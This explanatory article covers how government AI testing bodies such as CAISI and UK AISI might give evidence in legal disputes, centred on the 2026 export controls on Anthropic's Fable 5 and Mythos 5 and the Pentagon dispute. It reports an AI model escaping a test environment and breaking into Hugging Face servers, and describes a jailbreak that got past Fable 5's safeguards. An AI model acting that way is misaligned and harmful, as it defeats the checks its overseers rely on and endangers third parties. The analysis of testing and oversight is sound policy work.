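# Independence of government AI testing bodies that also give evidence in disputes

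## Testing bodies, disputes and the rules of evidence

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that runs its own tests on AI models, mostly the newest and most capable, to find out what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. The American body is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the European Union has the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

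Governments created these bodies mainly to inform themselves, but their findings can also be evidence in disputes. If a government blocks a model's release, a ministry cancels a contract, or someone sues a model's developer over an injury, one side will want the judge to see tests of what the model can do. The body's staff may then have to explain their work in court, advise whoever is deciding, or argue for an outcome. People disagree about whether staff can take on these roles and still run tests that everyone trusts.

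### Access and tests

In the United States, CAISI gets access to AI models through agreements with their developers. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before and after public release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements, so all five major American developers take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

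Developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse requests such as help writing malware. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) explained that CAISI wants to know what the model could do without them. The reason is that attackers sometimes get past safeguards, and a test of the guarded model would then understate the danger.

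No American law compels a developer to do any of this. The White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026, but that is voluntary too, and Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had released neither the document nor the metrics. In the EU, the AI Act gives the Commission power to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine a developer that refuses.

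The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year, describes the main kinds of test. Testers ask the model banks of questions and grade the answers with software. They give it a computer and a task, such as finding a hidden "flag" on another machine. They ask specialists to probe it for weaknesses, and they compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. A quick automated round takes a week or two, including the write-up, and the fullest kind takes several weeks. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and it thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Methods have improved since, but the results are still measurements with a margin of error, and someone else usually has to decide what to do about them.

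### Disputes and roles

Some disputes concern whether a developer may release a model or sell it abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Others concern deployment and procurement. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. A third kind concerns liability for harm. For example, a hospital might sue a developer because an intruder used the developer's model to lock up patient records.

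A public test could help outsiders most in liability suits. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people harmed by an AI system often cannot bring a claim, because they cannot prove that the system caused the harm or even recognise that it did. Disclosures and audits can help them trace the cause. Companies that are sued can also use disclosures and audits to show what a defensible process looks like.

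A testing body can take one of seven roles in such disputes. From the least involved to the most:

1. Author of a report that others cite. The body publishes its findings and stays away while lawyers quote them.
2. Factual witness. A member of staff tells the court what they did and saw: which version of the model, how many trials, what happened.
3. Expert witness. The same person gives an opinion, for instance that the results mean the model would help an amateur attacker.
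4. Friend of the court. The body files a written submission, also called an amicus brief, without formally joining either side.
5. Adviser to the decision-maker. Staff brief the official or judge who will decide, sometimes where neither side can hear or answer them.
6. Party. The body, or the department it belongs to, brings or defends the case and argues for an outcome.
7. Decision-maker. The body itself grants or refuses permission, and others challenge what it did.

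The ranking is approximate, because a private adviser may influence the result more than any witness, and a friend of the court can argue harder for one side than a careful expert would.

American staff cannot choose freely among these roles. The Commerce Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Testimony by Employees and the Production of Documents in Legal Proceedings* (1995), forbid any employee to testify about official work without approval from the department's lawyers. In a case between private parties, anyone who wants a CAISI employee as a factual witness must ask in writing at least 30 days ahead and show that the information is not reasonably available elsewhere. The employee may then testify only to facts within their personal knowledge that are not classified or privileged. A current employee may give expert opinion only for the United States or a party the Justice Department represents,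 unless the department's lawyers find exceptional circumstances and expect the testimony not to hurt the government's interests. If the United States is a party, the employee may not testify as an expert for anyone else at all.

One of the factors that the department's lawyers must weigh is "the appearance of improperly favoring one litigant over another". That sits oddly beside a rule under which CAISI's experts can, as a matter of course, help only the government. (The regulations do not apply when the Commerce Department itself is a party, as it would be in a suit over its export controls.)

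### Two ways to damage the tests

Testing an AI model involves many choices with no single right answer, including how hard to try to draw out an ability. Better prompts, extra training and added software tools can all raise a model's score, and AISI called it an open question how close such efforts come to the model's ceiling. They can also overstate the model's ability if testers tune it on the same tasks they later score. A tester who expects to defend a ban in court therefore has a reason to push a bit harder, and one who expects to defend an approval has a reason to stop. These incentives can affect results without either tester lying. Experiments on forensic experts have found a similar bias toward whichever side hired them.

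The same pressure also affects wording. Suppose a regulator allows a model to give dangerous help in at most 25% of trials of a certain kind. A testing body runs 40 trials, and the model gives dangerous help in 12 of them, or 30%. With so few trials, the 95% interval is wide, from about 18% to about 45%. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true rate about 95 times in 100.

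A neutral report might read:

> The model failed 12 of 40 trials (30%; 95% interval 18% to 45%). The 25% limit is within this interval, so these trials are not enough to show whether the model's failure rate exceeds it.

A prosecutor would prefer:

> The model exceeded the limit. It gave dangerous help in almost a third of trials, and its true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

And a defender:

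> The tests do not show that the model exceeds the limit. Its true failure rate could be as low as 18%.

Every number in all three is correct. The prosecutor's opening sentence is true of the 40 trials but unproven for the model. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 25% would fail 12 or more times in roughly 28% of such runs, so this result would not be very surprising from a model that complies. But the defender also omits that 30% remains the best single estimate of the failure rate, and that it is over the limit.

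Testers can also affect the result through scoring and the number of trials, which are less visible than wording. If two of the 12 failures were borderline, with the model giving half an answer, scoring them as passes would lower the count to 10 of 40, exactly 25%. If the body instead continued to 400 trials and the rate held at 30%, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%, all of it above the limit. A body that wanted to win against the developer would have a reason to keep testing, and one that wanted to clear the model would have a reason to stop at 40. Testers can remove most of this freedom by fixing the number of trials and the scoring rule before testing starts, provided nobody yet knows there will be a dispute.

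The second kind of damage is to the testing body's access. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off receives, among other things, a list of the model's flaws. If that list can be used in a lawsuit, it helps to prove that the developer knew about them. A cautious company lawyer would then advise sharing a finished model instead of an early version, providing fewer internal documents, and getting feedback by telephone. The company can follow that advice under a voluntary agreement. The EU's law prevents it from refusing outright, but it can still stop sharing more than the law requires.

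The Commerce Department's regulations offer some protection. The department will not release trade secrets, or material under a nondisclosure agreement, without proper consent, and an employee who lacks approval must respectfully decline to testify even if a judge orders it. But these rules bind only the government's staff, and they don't stop the injured person's lawyers from demanding the developer's own copy of the results.

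NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also investigates collapsed buildings, and Congress has barred the use of any part of its reports from those investigations as evidence in suits for damages arising from the matters they cover (Justia, *Structural failures*, 2024). That protection does not extend to tests of AI models. NTIA raised the idea of a safe harbour, meaning some protection from liability, to encourage companies to share safety information with each other, but some commenters doubted that developers should have one when their systems cause harm.

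It is hard to say how much less developers would share. They also benefit from testing, which finds flaws they can fix before release. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and that OpenAI was among the companies that had been urging them to preserve CAISI. So the relationship can survive some friction, but the episode does not show whether it would survive CAISI's staff testifying against one of those companies.

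### The case for giving evidence

Many people would argue the opposite, that testers should testify because it makes them better at testing. An opposing lawyer will ask why there were 40 trials, who scored the borderline answers, and whether anyone ran the test again after seeing the result. A tester who expects those questions writes down the protocol before running the test. In American criminal cases, the accused has a right to this kind of questioning. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot submit a certificate of forensic results in place of the analyst's testimony, because the analyst prepared it for use at trial. A U.S. Courts paper on later changes to the evidence rules summarises the ruling.

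Keeping government testers out of court also has a drawback, because the judge then hears from experts whom the parties chose and paid. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. That overlooks the government's own tests, but CAISI's assessments are now unpublished, so they would make little difference to an injured person. Judges do need expert help. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, part of a manual for federal judges, advise that a judge need not be a coder but must know which questions to ask, and that a particular case may require expert testimony on matters such as bias in an AI system's data.

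The argument is convincing for testimony about facts, since having to say under oath what happened in a particular test run probably doesn't harm a tester's work. It is less convincing for opinions, where the disagreement is mostly about whom the testers will speak for. A body that gives the same evidence to whichever side calls it gets the discipline of cross-examination with little temptation to slant its work. The Commerce regulations bar CAISI's staff from doing this, so if they became expert witnesses, they would nearly always testify for the government. Cross-examination can also do harm by teaching testers to write less down.

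### What American courts do with a test report

The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true. It applies to a written test report, whose author is not in court to answer questions. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public records, including factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. The exception concerns admissibility, which is whether the court may consider the evidence at all, rather than weight, which is how much the evidence counts once admitted.

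The leading case is *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), reproduced on FindLaw. A Navy training plane crashed, killing both pilots, and their spouses sued the manufacturer, blaming the engine. The manufacturer offered as evidence a Navy investigator's report suggesting that pilot error was the most probable cause. The spouses objected that this was an opinion, not a "factual finding". The Supreme Court held that a report's conclusions are admissible along with its facts if they rest on a factual investigation and the report is trustworthy. On the same conditions, a court could admit an AI testing body's judgement that a model poses a serious cyber risk, as well as its count of the model's failures.

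Independence matters in evidence law because it bears on trustworthiness. In notes reprinted by govinfo (2013), the committee that drafted the rule listed four factors for judges to consider: the timeliness of the investigation, the official's skill or experience, whether there was a hearing, and possible problems of motive. For motive, it cited *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), in which a railway tried to use its own engineer's account of a crossing accident. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the account because, in the drafters' summary, it "was prepared for use in litigating, not railroading". The drafters also noted that some courts had accepted accident reports required by statute, since these were not written with the lawsuit in mind.

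Results from a standing programme, on a schedule fixed before the dispute, should be admitted without much difficulty. Results that the body produced after the dispute began, to help one side, are open to the *Palmer* objection. Under the present text, in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018), the opponent must show a lack of trustworthiness. A judge who is persuaded can exclude all or part of the report. In a criminal case, the exception for official findings can be used only against the government, so prosecutors could not use a CAISI report under this exception to convict a developer.

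Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. A lawyer could therefore also argue that its tests are not legally authorised investigations covered by the rule, but NIST's general statutory powers probably authorise the tests.

The hearsay rule seldom matters when a company is challenging a government decision rather than suing over an injury. The judge normally reviews the administrative record, which is the set of documents the agency had when it decided. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the court sets the decision aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on car safety rules, courts have asked whether the agency looked at the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation connecting the facts to its choice. Judges are not supposed to substitute their own view of the science. But the developer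 could argue that a ban was arbitrary if the agency ignored its testers altogether, or if it banned the model in the example because it "exceeds 25%" without mentioning the interval the testers reported.

Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they review an agency's factual findings more leniently. From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but left the review of factual findings unchanged. In the invented case, then, whether 40 trials were enough is mostly for the agency to decide. If the limit is in a statute, the judge decides whether "25%" means the rate in the tests or the model's true rate.

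Judges may still listen to the agency on such points. *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a dispute about overtime pay, held that an agency's view carries weight according to its power to persuade, which depends on how thorough the agency was, how well it reasoned, and whether it has been consistent. A testing body drawn into disputes should worry most about consistency. If it reports a result of 12 out of 40 as inconclusive in March, then as a breach in October because it is trying to win a case, the developer's lawyers will use the change to argue that its view deserves less weight.

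### The English expert's duty

To counter bias, English civil courts require experts to help the court on matters within their expertise, a duty that overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them (rule 35.3 of the Civil Procedure Rules, quoted in ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35*, 2023). An accompanying direction says that experts' opinions should be "uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation" and that experts should not act as advocates (ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Practice Direction 35*, 2023). The US Federal Rules of Evidence do not state any such duty.

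On those terms, a member of AISI's staff who gave evidence about the 12 failures would have to give the court the whole interval, whichever side had called them. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) does not cover someone whom a party engages only as an adviser, but it applies as soon as that person is instructed to prepare evidence, so the duty can begin partway through their work. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, English courts can also direct the parties to share one expert. A public testing body seems well suited to that role, since it would not be working for one side alone.

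An expert's duty to the court is weakly enforced. In a case that the law firm Fenwick Elliott describes, Mr Justice Fraser criticised the claimants' expert and warned of a "worrying trend" of experts failing in their duties to the court. But he did not consider the expert's conduct enough, by itself, to justify a heavier award of costs against the claimants.

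## The US testing centre and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, apparently only days after CAISI, the department's own testing body, had tested them. Anthropic and the government settled the matter by negotiation in 18 days, so no judge had to decide whether the evidence justified the order. The dispute was mostly about technical facts that CAISI exists to check, and nearly everything the public knows about CAISI's results in the case comes from Anthropic.

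### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with unusually strict safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking attempts. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat those safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

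Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. With the right prompt, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon had its own interests in the matter, since it is a Glasswing partner and sells its own models.

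On Friday 12 June, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its account.

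The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees, because American export law can treat giving someone controlled technology as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, states that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

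Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. They took the order to be an "is informed" notice, by which the department tells a single company that a particular product needs a licence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They cited a rule on products that could serve a foreign military's intelligence work and asked what facts supported such a finding. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who prepared them.

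### The argument over the evidence

On the night of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, about one narrow technique. It had seen what it believed was the report behind the order, in which Fable 5 had found flaws that Anthropic considered minor. By 30 June it had done more testing, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several less capable models that found the same vulnerabilities, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic argued that if a finding like Amazon's justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

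The administration gave a very different account. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported a post by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Sacks wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Gold reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government believed the bypass gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic denied this.

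Testing could settle that disagreement. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock, because Amazon's researchers may not have tried anything harder. To find out, someone would need to use the technique on Fable 5 with tasks that Mythos 5 can do and older models can't. Anthropic had a commercial reason to look for one answer, and the department had already acted on the other. CAISI had agreements with all five major American developers and was better placed than almost anyone to run the comparison for both sides. The members of Congress requested something similar when they asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard.

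But the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported official concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. When Lutnick relaxed the controls two weeks later, the department said it had evaluated "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk of goods ending up with someone who should not have them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A test of the model can't show whether a customer is trustworthy, so CAISI's results would matter a great deal if the reason was the jailbreak but very little if it was the customer list. Lutnick gave no reason on 12 June, so nobody outside the government could tell which it was.

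### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Transformer reported that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with the company. On 26 June, a letter from Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, but did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

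The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

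Anthropic published a commitment to give "designated government partners" earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff working beside the evaluators. It also committed to reporting serious jailbreaks quickly and providing computing power for government testing. It didn't say that the government partners would be CAISI.

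These commitments would give the government's testers more information. But Anthropic made them while the government was keeping its products off the market, so it is hard to call the access voluntary in the way CAISI's earlier agreements were. Other developers would learn that cooperating with testers can get an order lifted, but that Anthropic's cooperation before the launch had not prevented one.

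### What CAISI tested and who decided

Public sources describe two rounds of testing by CAISI. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that Fall was briefed on what the model could do. Later in June, according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards, and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also listed the US government among those who attacked the safeguards before launch, but didn't name the agency, so there may have been an earlier round of CAISI testing.

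Transformer pointed out that Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have reported its findings only inside the government, but there is no way to tell without its own report.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer described a struggle for influence among Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico listed seven officials who weighed in on the first response, none of them from CAISI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI was therefore at most an adviser when the government imposed the controls, and a technical participant in the talks that ended them.

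The White House handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with even less formality. It asked the company to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI did so on 26 June. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the full public launch at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Transformer found that CAISI was peripheral here too. A request is worse than an order for evidence purposes, because a company that agrees to one has no formal decision to challenge, and the officials who made it never have to set out the tests they relied on.

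### Two jobs under one secretary

CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, are both part of the Commerce Department and answer to Lutnick, who signed the June letters. NIST announced in May that Lutnick had made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The CAISI staff who ask developers for unreleased models with the safeguards off therefore work for the person who can stop those developers from selling the models.

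CAISI's two jobs give it conflicting incentives. As part of the department, it has a reason to find that a controlled model was dangerous. As industry's contact, it has a reason to find that developers' models are safe, because it depends on agreements that developers can leave. These pressures don't reliably cancel out, because which one is stronger depends on who is in conflict with whom at the time. CAISI's agreements also allow evaluators from elsewhere in government to take part, and those evaluators give feedback through an interagency group that CAISI convenes, so a developer can't assume that what it shows CAISI will stay there.

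CAISI also has a small budget. According to Transformer, it has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* counted only the $10 million from Congress, which is about an eighth of AISI's budget. Computing power from Anthropic would help, but then a company whose models the government tests would be supplying some of the resources for the tests.

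CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though there is also a reasonable argument against putting someone who had just left Anthropic in charge of testing its models. Fall took over and resigned in July. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting director, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (Khanna, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

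The White House took control of what CAISI publishes at about the same time. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a classified process for deciding which models need special attention and a voluntary framework for reviewing them before release. Hindustan Times reported the following week that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. The officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI was therefore already under instructions not to publish any findings when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June.

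In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal.

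AP reported in November, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could change or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June give the second view some support. CAISI had relevant results that seem to have made little difference, so a direct line to the decision-makers would probably have helped. But a body that advises the White House privately becomes less useful as a public witness. If its staff later testify that a model is dangerous, the developer's lawyers will ask who saw the findings first and whether anyone asked for changes. To have both influence and credibility, an agency would need the power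 to publish its results whatever the White House decides to do about them. CAISI does not have that power now, although Congress has considered bills that would give the agency a basis in law.

### Tests of Chinese models

Despite the halt on publishing, CAISI published two assessments in July, both of models from Chinese companies. CAISI (2026) had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

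On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers put each model in a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

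CAISI gets early access to American models from their developers and publishes comparisons of those models with foreign competitors. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models align with Communist Party talking points. Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI has stopped publishing this work. If Moonshot ever sued over a ban on its models, its lawyers would argue that CAISI was working for the opposing side.

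The assessments give them limited material. The testers disclosed that they had turned off the American models' safeguards, which is reasonable for measuring the most a model can do but makes the American models look more dangerous than the versions people can buy. They also noted that their simulated network had no active defenders. They reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six and seven in ten for the most reliable models. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from about 2% to about 40%, calculated the same way as in the earlier example of 12 failures in 40 trials, so a court should treat that gap with some caution. The British testers' involvement also counts in the assessment's favour, since they don't work for Lutnick.

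These results could soon matter in contract disputes. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement, and a supplier that loses a sale because of a CAISI test will want to see the test.

### The lawsuit over the rules

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with some exemptions. It wants the unpublished testing framework that the White House finalised in August, the names of participating companies, the terms they accepted and the criteria for choosing "trusted partners" who get early access to restricted models. The administration had acknowledged that the framework was not classified. Protect Democracy had asked four agencies for the records on 7 August, and none had produced any by the time it sued.

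The defendants are the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury and two White House offices. CAISI isn't among them, and Protect Democracy did not ask for any model's test results. Even a complete victory would reveal how the government decides but not what its testers found. That would still help in later disputes. Protect Democracy wrote, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." A developer that knew the criteria could at least argue that the government had not followed them, and a judge could ask which test results were relevant to each one.

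Protect Democracy contrasted this secrecy with the response after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators it had invited in, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. The private evaluators thus told the public more about that incident than CAISI could about the models its own department had taken off the market.

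### Whether CAISI's scientists could testify

If Anthropic had sued over the June order and wanted a CAISI scientist to describe the tests, the Commerce Department's limits on employee testimony would not have applied, because the department would have been a party. Anthropic could have sought a subpoena, and the government could have resisted it by claiming that the tests were classified or part of its confidential internal deliberations. A separate ethics rule for federal employees would still have prevented the scientist from appearing as Anthropic's expert without the department's authorisation, so at best the company would have got a factual witness.

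A court might not have considered CAISI's findings. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, so Anthropic could not simply have argued that the order was arbitrary because it ignored those findings. It would have had to claim that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and a judge can often decide those questions without hearing how well a classifier worked.

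The department's testimony rules apply in full to disputes between private parties. Suppose a business customer sues Anthropic for losses during the shutdown, arguing that the company caused the order by launching Fable 5 with weak safeguards. Anthropic would want a CAISI scientist to repeat that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But it would struggle to show that it couldn't get the information elsewhere, since it has extensive tests of its own. Even if the department's lawyers let the scientist testify, the scientist probably couldn't repeat that description, because it is an opinion rather than a fact. The customer would face the same limits if it thought the tests would help its case.

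The lawyers who would approve or refuse the testimony also work for the department that issued the order. They may apply the rules conscientiously, but a company trying to show that the order was unjustified would have reason to doubt that they will.

### What an unpublished evaluation could prove

The results of an unpublished test are most useful to people who already have them. The government can give them to a judge when they help its case and otherwise not mention them, at least until someone with the power to demand them learns that they exist. The developer may receive feedback and can quote the favourable parts, as Anthropic did. Someone injured by an AI system usually doesn't know the test took place, so they may not think to ask the developer for its copy.

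Anthropic's sentence about CAISI would be weak evidence in court. If the company offered it to prove that the safeguards were strong, the other side would object that it is hearsay, because it is Anthropic's account of what some researchers concluded. The exception for public records would not help, because a company's blog post isn't a public record. Even if a judge admitted the sentence, it would prove little because it gives no number of attempts, failure rate or margin of error.

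CAISI's own reports would be much better evidence, though a judge would probably give more weight to the first round of testing than to the second. The tests before the order seem to have been part of CAISI's normal work, so a judge would have little reason to suspect that the testers had the dispute in mind. CAISI tested the new classifier while Anthropic and the department were negotiating and both wanted a result that would let them end the matter. An opposing lawyer could fairly ask whether that affected how hard the testers tried to break the classifier.

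Even the earlier results would have settled less than either side might hope. A finding that the safeguards had held would help Anthropic argue that the department had disregarded its own experts. The government could reply that CAISI hadn't tried Amazon's technique, and that one successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail. If CAISI had tried the technique, a finding that it unlocked only easy tasks would make Anthropic's case far stronger, while a finding that it unlocked difficult ones would do the same for the government's. The dispute depended largely on that result, and neither the government nor Anthropic has published what CAISI found.

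## Anthropic v. Department of War: two courts weigh one agency's evidence

Anthropic and the government settled their dispute over the June export controls before any judge reviewed the evidence. An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to two courts, and both had to decide whether the government had good enough reasons to treat Anthropic's Claude models as a danger to military systems. Most of those reasons came from a four-page memorandum by the official who was negotiating the company's contract. The California court found the government's case baseless, while the Washington court found "ample support" for it.

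### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic it wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they were cutting ties with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes: section 3252 of title 10, a power Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

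Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The section 3252 case went to Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, together with complaints about the social media announcements.

### The memorandum of 2 March

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the government's evidence. In it, Lin reviewed the administrative record and called the record slim. The record's only analysis was a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome.

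Michael made three technical claims. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He warned of "drift", meaning the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also described Claude as a black box, whose workings outsiders can't properly inspect and which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

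Michael's other reasons had little to do with software. Anthropic had insisted on its terms, supposedly demanded an "approval role" in operations, discussed the dispute in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He wrote that this conduct had turned a manageable business negotiation into an unacceptable threat.

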